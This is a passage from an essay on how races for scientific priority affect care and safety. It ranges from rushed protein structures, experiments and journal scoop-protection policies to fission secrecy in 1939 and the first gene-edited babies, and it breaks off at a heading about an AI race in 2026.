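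The scientists also reported which of six checks they would make before submitting a paper, such as repeating the key experiments or reviewing the analysis. A likely rival lowered their average score by 3.4%. Hill and Stein's appendix shows the clearest declines in additional experiments and proofreading. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that rivalry makes researchers much faster and only slightly more careless. The true effect on care could be larger, because scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

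The same survey covered nine other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and more than 8,000 scientists answered. In every field, those who imagined a rival planned to finish sooner, and in almost every field they planned fewer checks. The link between a project's importance and the expected number of rivals was much stronger in structural biology than elsewhere. Structural biologists have a fairly clear list of unsolved proteins and can agree on which matter most. In a field where people disagree about what is important, or can't predict it, rivals are less likely to choose the same problem, so haste may be less concentrated in the most important work.

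### What rough structures cost

Whether low quality matters depends on how a structure will be used. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein generally requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35% of the structures from scientists outside structural-genomics groups missed that standard.

Scientists often solved the same protein again, and the best later versions closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and it usually required new crystals and new X-ray data. Suppose that a careful scientist needs a year to reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms, while a hurried one publishes at 3.0 after six months. If a second scientist then has to spend a full year to reach 2.5, the two have spent eighteen months on a structure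 that one careful scientist could have finished in twelve.

In that example the waste is the cost of the rushed first attempt. Hill and Stein put this at $120,000 per structure, based on the estimated cost of replicating the archive, and multiplied it by the number of repeated structures. Counting only repeats that improved on every part of the original gives about $2.3 billion since 1971, and counting all repeats gives $6.6 billion. Varying the cost per structure from $80,000 to $160,000 widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Estimates near the middle of that range are comparable to the cost of the Human Genome Project.

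Hill and Stein consider this range conservative because it leaves out the harm done while drug developers and others wait for a better structure. However, the upper end is probably too high, because it includes repeats that improved nothing. Scientists sometimes solve a protein again for other reasons, such as to see it attached to a different molecule, and better equipment would have led them to redo some old structures even if nobody had rushed. A later team may also save time by starting from the first structure, as many losing teams did. Finally, the estimate omits the benefit of having a rough structure months earlier.

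Structural biologists once had a custom that limited this kind of haste. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others would usually leave that team to finish the work. In the model, this is a good point to end a race, because several teams can attempt the uncertain step of getting started, and the one that succeeds can then take its time over the more predictable work of improving the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. It also had a disadvantage that the model leaves out, which is that a team with an exclusive claim may be slow or mistaken. The King's group had a similar claim to DNA, but Watson and Crick found the structure first.

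## Experiments with competition and rules that protect the runner-up

Structural biologists used to end races by giving one team an exclusive claim. Some journals now use a milder remedy, letting the losing team publish too. Either remedy makes research more careful only if rivalry causes haste. Data from the protein archive can't fully settle whether it does, because important proteins may also be harder to solve. Experiments give clearer evidence because the experimenter decides who has a rival.

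### A guessing game with a rival

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), students at Arizona State University played a computer game. Each player saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding either yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was in the majority. Players could click on tiles to reveal their colours, at most one per second. The majority colour had 13, 15 or 17 tiles, but players didn't know this. They could guess at any time and then moved on to the next grid. A correct guess earned one point and a wrong guess lost one. The game paid 15 cents per point, plus $5 for taking part.

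More clicks made a guess more likely to be right but took longer. For example, if every possible grid was equally likely, someone who had seen six yellow tiles and one blue had about an 88% chance of being right by guessing yellow.

Some players worked alone for 20 minutes. Others raced against the recorded performance of an earlier solo player on the same grids. A racer's guess neither won nor lost anything if the recorded player had already guessed correctly, but it counted as usual if the recorded player had guessed wrong. Half of all players also had to solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so they could beat a rival by calculating faster instead of guessing earlier.

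A player who is right with probability *p* expects 2*p* − 1 points from guessing first and (2*p* − 1)(1 − *q*) from guessing second, where *q* is the probability that the rival was right. If the rival is right 90% of the time, a player who is 80% sure expects 0.6 points from guessing first, but only 0.09 from waiting until 95% sure and guessing second.

The final sample was 260 players. Racers revealed 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than solo players, and their chance of guessing correctly was 7 percentage points lower. Among players who had to do arithmetic, racers revealed 3.1 fewer tiles and were again 7 points less accurate. They solved the arithmetic problems no faster than solo players did. Earlier experiments had found that competition makes people work harder, but Tiokhin and Derex suggest that their players instead guessed sooner because it was an easier way to win. The problems may also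 have been too easy for anyone to speed up much.

The design may exaggerate the effect. Racers stopped when they had worked through their rival's grids, while solo players always played for 20 minutes. Guessing early may therefore have let racers leave sooner, an incentive unrelated to priority.

A game played for 15 cents a guess can show whether a reward makes people more or less careful, but not how large the effect would be among scientists. The students cut corners even though they lost as much for an error as they earned for a success. A published error often does a scientist little harm, or does harm only years later, so the temptation to cut corners could be stronger in science. On the other hand, scientists can switch to a problem with fewer rivals, and a mistake may spoil their next project, whereas each grid in the game was separate from the rest.

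The recorded rivals also couldn't react to the player, whereas both sides can react in a real race. Such reactions need not lead to ever hastier guesses. If a rival guesses when only 60% sure, a player who is equally hasty expects 0.2 points, while one who reveals every tile and comes second expects 0.4. The careful player does better because the game reveals the rival's mistake at once and gives full credit to the next correct answer. Scientists can rely on the same advantage only if somebody checks the first result.

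### How rewards select for small samples

Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan followed this up in 2021 with a computer simulation of a scientific community, which Tiokhin describes in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* The simulated scientists differ in how large a sample they collect for each study. Larger samples are more likely to detect a real effect, but they take longer to collect, so a rival is more likely to publish first. Each new generation mostly copies the scientists who earned the most. When the first to publish received most of the reward, sample sizes shrank over the generations, without any scientist having to be careless on purpose. Fiercer competition shrank them further.

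An invented example shows how the tested reforms can work. Suppose a study takes 20 days to set up and one more day for each participant. It detects a real effect 30% of the time with 20 participants and 80% of the time with 80 participants. Every effect is real, and a positive result earns one unit of credit. A rival scoops 10% of the smaller studies, which take 40 days, and 23% of the larger ones, which take 100 days. The table gives the average credit from 400 days of work.

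| Rules | Studies with 20 participants | Studies with 80 participants |
|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Winner-take-all | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Scooped studies earn full credit | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Winner-take-all, but set-up takes 100 days | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Scooped studies and negative results earn full credit | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Without rivals, the larger study is slightly better for the scientist, but the danger of being scooped makes the smaller one better. Rewarding the runner-up in full makes the larger study better again, because delay no longer reduces credit. In the simulation, rewarding runners-up more also led to larger samples. However, ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* reports that some scientists kept working on questions that already had several published results, so the community addressed fewer questions. Rewarding runners-up also weakens the incentive to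 pursue stronger approaches, which was Strevens's reason for defending the priority rule.

A longer set-up time for each study most affects scientists who run many small studies, because they must set up more often. It also lowers output. In the example, a scientist with 400 days can complete ten small studies or four large ones when set-up takes 20 days, but only about three small or two large ones when it takes 100.

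Rewarding negative results backfired in the simulation, although many reformers want journals to publish more of them. The reward did not depend on a study's size, and small studies are quick but often miss real effects. In the last row of the table, seven of the ten small studies would wrongly report no effect, and their author would still earn two and a half times as much as a more careful colleague. Protection against scooping does not prevent this.

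One journal reviewer told the team that its main results seemed "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". This is a fair complaint about the finding that races lead to smaller samples, since the model makes large samples slower to collect and penalizes lateness. It is less fair about the drawbacks of the reforms, which are easier to overlook. Neither the simulation nor the example measures how large these effects are in real science.

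The simulation belongs to a line of work that began with Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath's model in "The natural selection of bad science" (2016). In that model, as *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes it, rewarding scientists for publishing more papers lowers the quality of research, whatever individual scientists intend. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) disputes the assumption that more papers must mean worse ones. Research teams have grown, so scientists can publish more by joining other people's projects, without doing worse work on any of them. This weakens the case for treating a long publication list as a sign of poor work. The argument has less bearing on races, because somebody in each team still has to decide when the sample is large enough.

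### Scoop protection at journals

Under scoop protection, a journal promises not to reject a paper merely because a rival has just published the same finding. The neuroscientist Eve Marder, then a deputy editor of the biology journal *eLife*, defended its policy in *Beyond scoops to best practices* (2017), writing that many people know researchers who skipped controls because they feared being scooped. *eLife* set no fixed period. It would not penalise a paper if a similar one had appeared "a few weeks or months earlier", but it might still turn down work that repeated a finding from years before.

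*PLOS Biology*'s *The importance of being second* (2018) defines scooping loosely, as two independent groups studying the same system and getting the same or similar results, with one publishing first. The journal gives the second group six months from the first group's paper or preprint (a version posted online before peer review) to submit its own paper, which must still meet the journal's other standards. The publisher's current rules, in PLOS's *Complementary Research*, also protect authors if similar work appears after they submit. PLOS expects authors to cite and discuss the paper that was published first.

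A fixed period is easy to understand, but a fast laboratory might start and finish a copy in that time. The journal *Cell Reports*, in an editorial quoted in *On the myth of "Scooping"*, instead considers whether the two projects overlapped in time and whether the first paper was too recent to have inspired the second. This excludes imitators more directly, but editors must judge each case.

Jacob Corn, who ran a gene-editing laboratory in Berkeley, was an early user of the *PLOS Biology* policy. His group had found that some guide molecules used in CRISPR gene editing set off an immune response in human cells. The group finished the text of its paper on 21 February 2018. Two days later, Corn learned that Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory in South Korea had published much the same conclusion. Corn's group submitted its paper on 26 February without adding any experiments, and the journal published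 it that summer. Kim and Corn (2018), in *Sometimes you’re the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, both welcomed the outcome. Kim expected the second paper to bring more attention to the first.

The policy rescued a sound piece of work and gave readers an independent check with almost no extra effort. But it can't have made Corn's group more careful, because Corn heard of it from an editor only after Kim's paper came out. In *Worried about scooping?* (2022), a researcher at the Sainsbury Laboratory in England expresses surprise at how many biologists had never heard of such policies.

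PLOS later extended its six-month protection to all its journals that select papers for novelty. Its blog post, also called *The importance of being second*, reports that the scooped papers *PLOS Biology* considered were thorough and of high quality. This is the publisher's opinion of its own policy, and there seems to be little independent evidence on whether authors now take longer or do more checks. Protection may matter where it applies, because editors and reviewers seemed to cause most of the penalty for losing in protein research, and a runner-up may mainly lack a place in a good journal. But the fear of losing would fade only if the most prestigious journals offered protection.

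eLife changed its whole system in January 2023. eLife now publishes every paper it sends for review, together with the reviewers' assessment, and no longer accepts or rejects papers afterwards. A rival's paper therefore can't cause a rejection at that stage, although editors still choose which papers to send out.

Researchers also protect themselves by posting preprints. In *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), computing researchers describe doing this before peer review so that nobody can scoop them while they wait. One spoke of "putting a time stamp on the idea". Preprints remove the delay that reviewers cause, but teams that once raced to publish in a journal may now have to race to post a preprint, which nobody checks first.

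### Registered reports

Scientists also worry that a careful study will find nothing and go unpublished. With a registered report, the journal accepts the study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and the scientists then only have to carry out the plan as they said they would.

Tiokhin and Derex's experiment was a registered report. They submitted their predictions and planned analyses along with a pilot study of 47 players. In the pilot, racers solved about 2.6 more arithmetic problems per minute than solo players. In the full experiment, which measured solving speed slightly differently, racers were no faster than solo players. The journal published this failed prediction alongside the successful ones. A team afraid of being scooped might have published the pilot and concluded that competition makes people work harder.

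This arrangement avoids the problem with negative results seen in the 2021 simulation, because reviewers can insist on a large enough sample before the journal commits to publication. Tiokhin and Derex, for example, used their pilot to estimate the smallest effect they could detect with 260 players. Preparing a plan and defending it to reviewers also makes a study take more effort to start, which in the simulation favours fewer, larger studies.

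*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) models a planner who could rule out all manipulation of results by requiring a costly guarantee. The planner sometimes chooses not to, because the guarantee makes research too expensive. A registered report also takes time at the start, when a rival may already be collecting data. It suits experiments that test a stated prediction much better than work like Watson and Crick's, in which scientists try one model after another until something fits.

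### When the first result is wrong

Romero objects that Strevens's defence of the priority rule assumes the winner's result is right. Peer reviewers can check whether a study's methods look sound, but they don't repeat the study, so the winner gets the credit before anyone knows whether the finding is real.

Under a winner-take-all rule, the second team to reach a result receives no credit, even though its work can make the finding much more reliable. Suppose that one in ten of the hypotheses scientists test is true, that a study detects a true effect 30% of the time, and that it wrongly reports a false one 5% of the time. A positive result is then right only 40% of the time. If an independent team gets the same result, the figure rises to 80%.

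Romero's main example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem. Participants took a memory test and then practised some of the words, and they seemed to have remembered those words better in the earlier test. The paper reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 people in all, passed review at a leading journal and appeared to be evidence for extrasensory perception. Stuart Ritchie and colleagues repeated the work in three laboratories and found no such effect. The same journal rejected their paper because the journal did not publish direct replications, and a second journal rejected it for the same reason. *PLOS ONE*, which has never required novelty, published it in 2012.

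Many findings less strange than Bem's have also failed to replicate. A large project in 2015 reproduced about 39% of the psychology results it tested. In 2012 scientists at the company Amgen reported that they could reproduce only 11% of 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research, and that other scientists had cited the failed papers about as often as the rest. Later projects reproduced about 60% of social science experiments and 70% of results in experimental philosophy. A failure to reproduce doesn't prove that the original was wrong, and none of these figures separates the effect of the priority rule from other causes, such as small samples or journals' preference for positive results. The citation figures are the most telling, because they suggest that the authors lost little by being wrong.

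Romero accepts that the assumption behind Strevens's argument is reasonable for the discoveries in mathematics and physics that Merton had in mind. The objection therefore weakens the case for the priority rule mainly in experimental fields where results are noisy and few people check them. Scoop protection partly answers the objection by rewarding a second team that was already working on the same problem, but it doesn't reward someone who sets out to test an old result. *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) proposes a separate reward system for that work, since nobody in the affected fields is explicitly responsible for it.

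Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, reaches a gloomier conclusion. Let *p* be the probability that a result will hold up. A scientist chooses how high *p* should be before publishing, and *λ*(*p*) is the number of studies that scientist can then finish per year, which falls as *p* rises. Reviewers accept a correct result with probability *β* and a wrong one with probability *α*. A correct publication earns credit *c*ₐ and a wrong one earns *c*ₑ. Expected credit per year is

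*λ*(*p*) × [*c*ₐ*βp* + *c*ₑ*α*(1 − *p*)].

The value to society has the same form, except that a wrong publication is worth less than the credit its author gets for it. Heesen proves that a scientist who maximizes credit will then never aim for a higher *p* than is best for society, and will normally aim for a lower one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that *λ*(*p*) = 1 − *p*², Heesen's own illustration, and that reviewers accept every correct result and half of the wrong ones. If a wrong publication earns as much credit as a correct one, the scientist maximizes credit by publishing when 33% sure. For society, it would be best to wait until the scientist is 58% sure if wrong publications are merely useless, and 70% sure if each one does as much harm as a correct one does good.

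This model has no rival scientist. The scientist hurries to publish more papers, so the problem would remain even if every journal protected the runner-up perfectly. Publishing negative results and committing to analyses in advance would not remove it either, because the model contains neither publication bias nor manipulated data. Perfect reviewers would solve the problem, but nobody can predict perfectly which results will hold up. Stricter reviewers would let fewer errors through but might also reject more correct results. A cap on the number of papers could work only if it were set at the right level for each scientist. The most promising change may be to take credit away when a result fails, for example by making hiring committees aware of the failure, though Heesen doubts that this would be easy.

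The word "inevitable" in Heesen's title is too strong for people who also care about being right. Heesen concedes that other motives could offset the incentive, but thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if they offset it exactly. In *Expediting the Flow of Knowledge Versus Rushing into Print*, Heesen (2025) applies the argument to cold fusion. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple tabletop device, and other laboratories soon failed to reproduce it. Many laboratories tried because the claim was so important, whereas most published errors attract much less attention.

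### What speed is worth

Heesen's model implies that even a scientist who cared only about society should publish before being certain, because the last few percentage points of certainty take the longest to gain. With the numbers above, and assuming that wrong papers are useless but harmless, scientists who insisted on being 90% sure would produce fewer than half as many correct results per year as those who stopped at 58%.

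Cohen (2017), in *How should novelty be valued in science?*, argues that the priority rule benefits science by getting new ideas quickly to other scientists who can use them. Authors also have reason to be careful, because rivals who want to build on a result are likely to find its mistakes. Cohen worries that funders and journals have upset this balance between speed and care by valuing novelty too highly. The Amgen figures support this worry, since they suggest that colleagues often cite a result without discovering that it is wrong.

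Speed matters more the longer everyone would otherwise have waited for the result. If a rival is close behind, rushing brings the result only slightly sooner, while an error may take years to correct, as errors in rough protein structures often did.

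## Nuclear fission in 1939 and gene-edited babies in 2018

A wrong result misleads other scientists, but they can check it. A correct result may be more dangerous if it shows how to build a weapon, and some experiments endanger people before anyone publishes the results. The priority rule does little to discourage scientists from putting others at risk in these ways. Physicists who studied uranium in 1939 had to decide whether the danger of a bomb was reason enough to give up publishing first. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, after exposing them to risks that most scientists in the field considered unacceptable.

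### Szilard's request

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus splits in two, a process called fission, which releases energy. If each fission also released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might be used to generate power or to make a bomb that could destroy a city. Nobody yet knew whether fission released any neutrons.

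Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, had feared a discovery like this for more than five years. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard had proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien and thought a chain reaction would not work.

In January 1939 Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, went to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

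Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February, in the first of their letters on fission. He warned of bombs but made no definite request, and promised to cable if the Americans decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about the fission experiments at Columbia and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot and two colleagues, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

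The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and once the equipment was ready the experiment took one afternoon. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and arranged for the journal to delay publication. When they learned of the Paris paper, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard objected that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

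While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends tried to persuade more physicists to keep their results out of print. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until they were certain to do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the secret but went along.

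Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard asked again, and Joliot answered that the group should publish now. On 7 April the French group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which the journal published on 22 April. Pegram decided that Columbia should publish too.

### Why Paris and Columbia published

Joliot cared about being first. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart’s Interview*, Weart describes how Joliot and his wife, Irène Curie, narrowly missed discovering both the neutron and the positron. When they found artificial radioactivity in 1934, Joliot danced around the room because this time they were not too late. When Halban wanted to bring Kowarski into the fission work in January 1939, Joliot asked whether Kowarski was entitled to the "great renown" that anyone who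 worked on it would acquire, according to recollections collected by Delime (2022). In the museum's *Lew Kowarski’s Interview*, Kowarski remembered that the three men joked about which Nobel Prize they would win first.

The race was also very close. In another part of the same interview, published separately by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Kowarski said that one of the Paris experiments gave its result eight days before Fermi's and the other eight days after. Baldwin shows in *‘Keeping in the race’* (2013) that the letters column of *Nature* had become a major outlet for short reports of new findings, so physicists could claim such results quickly.

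But the French had other reasons to publish, according to Weart, who drew on their later recollections. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. The group thought an atomic bomb was many years away, because physicists then imagined one made of tons of natural uranium. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees with no backing from Fermi or Bohr. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. And they feared that if they stayed silent, others would get the credit, and that without it they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power.

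Joliot gave a narrower explanation at the time. In a letter to Szilard on 19 April, he accepted the principle of an agreement but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He added that journals and newspapers had already explained what fission might do, and said he had no other reasons. The letter is weak evidence about rivalry, because few scientists would tell a colleague that they had published a dangerous result in order to win. The admission, years later, that the group had feared being eclipsed is more believable because it is unflattering.

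The French group's later conduct suggests that rivalry alone did not determine whether they published. After war broke out in September 1939, they stopped publishing on fission. They left an account of their latest work in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences, which protected their claim to priority while keeping the work secret. Evidently they could withhold results once they took the military danger seriously and expected other laboratories to withhold theirs.

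Fermi more clearly acted on principle. A physicist who mainly wanted credit would hardly have agreed to delay a paper while knowing that researchers in Paris were working on the same problem. Fermi's doubts about the danger probably mattered too. Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

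Mistakes also contributed to both decisions. In March an American news service had wrongly reported that the Paris result confirmed one the Washington group announced in February. The Washington physicists had seen different neutrons, which emerge seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French cited the February announcement in their refusal. At Columbia, Rabi discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the group's results, and concluded that they had already spread. But Goldhaber had heard of them from Szilard and had promised to keep them secret. By Szilard's account, Pegram relied on Rabi's conclusion.

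### Why one refusal was enough

A single laboratory could end the secrecy by publishing, so doubt about the others' silence and rivalry for credit reinforced each other. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory values the credit for publishing at 2 and the safety from everyone's silence at 10. Five other laboratories could publish the same result, and each has a 70% chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all five do so is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so silence is worth only 1.7 on average. The laboratory therefore publishes, even though it values safety five times as much as credit.

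Szilard's plan to have journals receive papers but not print them would have changed this calculation. If a dated manuscript preserved most of the credit, so that the laboratory lost only 0.5 by waiting, it would stay silent. But once another laboratory has refused to withhold its papers, staying silent no longer makes anyone safer, and even a small loss of credit is a reason to publish. The physicist Eugene Wigner had warned British colleagues in writing that American scientists might lose out if others published and they did not.

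Szilard thought Columbia should stay silent anyway. He reasoned that Joliot would then have to stop publishing too, because Columbia could read Joliot's results but he could not read Columbia's. This might have worked in time, but it required the Columbia physicists to let a rival take credit for work they had already done.

The April paper quickly led George Thomson to warn the British government. In Germany, it led Georg Joos to write to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth to write to the War Office. The paper was more alarming because it overestimated the number of neutrons released per fission, which is about 2.5. The Columbia group's estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible.

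Weart may overstate the harm when he calls the failure of Szilard's effort disastrous, since German physicists already knew about fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves. Publication probably brought the official programmes forward rather than causing them. But science gained little from the haste, because Columbia had much the same results ready to print.

### The censorship of 1940

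American journals kept publishing fission research after the war began in Europe. In February 1940, Szilard held back a long paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis already in proof. Szilard also saw that withholding research harmed young physicists more than famous ones. He suggested to a government committee that physicists who were not yet well known should receive extra salary for not publishing, but the committee left censorship to the scientists.

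That spring Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to slow them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but agreed when Pegram asked. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the German project was small and might have failed even with the correct measurement.

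A general system came only after another dangerous paper had appeared. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on the first step in making plutonium, a new element that can fuel a bomb. The two had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun asking editors to send papers on uranium to a committee under the National Academy of Sciences. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

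Within a few weeks the system covered American fission research, although no law required anyone to take part. APS News (2024) reports that the *Physical Review* published its withheld papers in 1946.

Breit's protection of priority may have helped, but Szilard had offered much the same in 1939, and other conditions had changed more since then. European laboratories had already stopped publishing, so American physicists no longer had to fear that a foreign rival would take the credit. A respected academy made the request, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through a few editors. Above all, France was falling to Germany. Ernest Lawrence, who headed a large laboratory in Berkeley, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

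The physicists limited what they published but continued their research. They wanted to stop Germany from getting a bomb first, and many of them went on to help the United States build the two bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Withholding results may have protected people threatened by Germany, but it did not protect the people of those cities.

### The first gene-edited babies

The danger in He Jiankui's experiment came from the work itself, so delaying publication could not have prevented it. In November 2018, He Jiankui, then at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced at a conference in Hong Kong that twin girls had been born from edited embryos. His team had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene CCR5. Most strains of HIV cannot enter cells without the protein this gene makes, and people born without working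 copies of the gene are highly resistant to the virus.

The known dangers were serious. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place or edit only some of an embryo's cells, so a test on a few cells may not reveal the damage. The girls could pass any error to their children. Losing CCR5 also seems to make some other infections more dangerous, including West Nile virus. The girls gained very little in return. Only their father had HIV, and clinics could already prevent a man from infecting his child by washing the sperm. The edits did not even reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene.

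The team evaded several checks meant to prevent such an experiment. The Jakarta Post's *China jails scientist who gene edited babies* (2019) reports that the court found the researchers had forged ethical review papers and were not qualified as doctors. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so other men gave blood in the fathers' place. The consent form described the experiment as an AIDS vaccine project. State media said He Jiankui had deceived both the subjects and the medical authorities, according to *He Jiankui gets 3 years* (2019), a report reposted by Ohio State University.

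In December 2019 the Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, of illegal medical practice. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang received two years, and Qin a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty. The trial also confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born.

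The court found that the three had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". This is not strong evidence of motive by itself, because the trial was closed and Chinese officials had an interest in blaming a few ambitious individuals. The team's own preparations are better evidence. In their ethics application, the researchers wrote that they hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive field, and predicted that their work would surpass the invention of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had won a Nobel Prize. He Jiankui prepared promotional videos and a scientific paper before the announcement. He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility to set an example as well as to achieve a first.

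He Jiankui also had business interests in genetics and said he wanted to help families affected by HIV. These motives fit his choice of a medical project, but the wish to be first better explains why he acted so soon. There is little sign that any other team was about to create gene-edited babies, so he may have been racing against imagined rivals, as some structural biologists do.

### Scientists refuse the credit

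Scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. More than a hundred Chinese researchers signed a letter calling it crazy, and the organisers of the Hong Kong conference called it irresponsible. No leading journal published the paper. Times Higher Education notes that *MIT Technology Review* released excerpts a year later to show how the manuscript ignored ethical and scientific norms.

Yet refusing He Jiankui credit could not erase his priority, since even hostile accounts identify him as the creator of the first gene-edited babies. His colleagues could withhold esteem, citations and jobs, but they could not stop him from becoming famous, and some people may find notoriety a tolerable substitute for esteem.

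This sanction also deters only researchers who expect it. The pioneers of IVF faced fierce criticism in the 1970s, and one of them, Robert Edwards, won the Nobel Prize in 2010. A researcher who remembers that history may expect acclaim to follow early condemnation. An international summit had already declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos in pregnancies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Several American scientists knew of the plan and some privately advised against it, but they did not stop it.

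In June 2019, seven months after He Jiankui's announcement, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he was considering implanting embryos with edits to the same gene. Rebrikov had seen how scientists treated He Jiankui, who had not yet been sentenced to prison. This is the best evidence that disgrace alone is a weak deterrent. Russian health officials said such work would be premature, and Rebrikov did not go ahead. The threat of legal action probably deters scientists more than losing credit does, especially if it comes before an embryo is implanted.

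Credit matters even less to companies that expect to earn money from customers. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. Later that year a company called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its founders said they would not proceed to a pregnancy unless research showed that the editing was safe. Scientists' disapproval might make it harder for such a company to recruit, but would not necessarily put off investors or parents.

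### Stopping before anyone is close

In December 2024, by contrast, 38 scientists argued against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*. Many molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists warned that such bacteria might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt.

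Some of those who signed the warning were giving up a chance to be first. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell but abandoned that goal after learning of the danger. Craig Venter, whose company had raced the public genome project, also signed.

This was much easier because the group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so no one had a finished paper to withhold. The Columbia physicists had already submitted theirs to the journal when Szilard asked them to wait. Scientists can more easily give up a prize that is distant and uncertain, and publishing a warning in *Science* also brings them some credit.

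The small number of laboratories and the high cost also helped. Building a whole mirror bacterium would take years of specialised work, so funders have time to stop it. Szilard, by contrast, could test for neutrons in an afternoon with borrowed money, and a small team could edit embryos with tools that many laboratories owned. Mirror-life researchers also don't have to give up their whole field, because they can keep studying individual mirror molecules. These may work as long-lasting drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly.

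Whether researchers agree to stop may depend most on the nature of the danger. In 1939 each side had reason to fear that the other would get a bomb first, so stopping research seemed dangerous. Mirror bacteria would threaten their makers' own country as much as any other, so no government gains much from making them first. A shared warning therefore had more influence with mirror bacteria than with embryo editing, where one researcher could hope to gain personally while the children bore the risk.

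No laboratory has yet come close enough to creating mirror bacteria to test the agreement. Scientists who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 broadly opposed creating them but disagreed about how much of the research leading up to them to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins, is a particularly hard case. It could make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce and would earn its inventors great credit, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building the bacterium.

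## The Navier–Stokes race between AI groups in 2026

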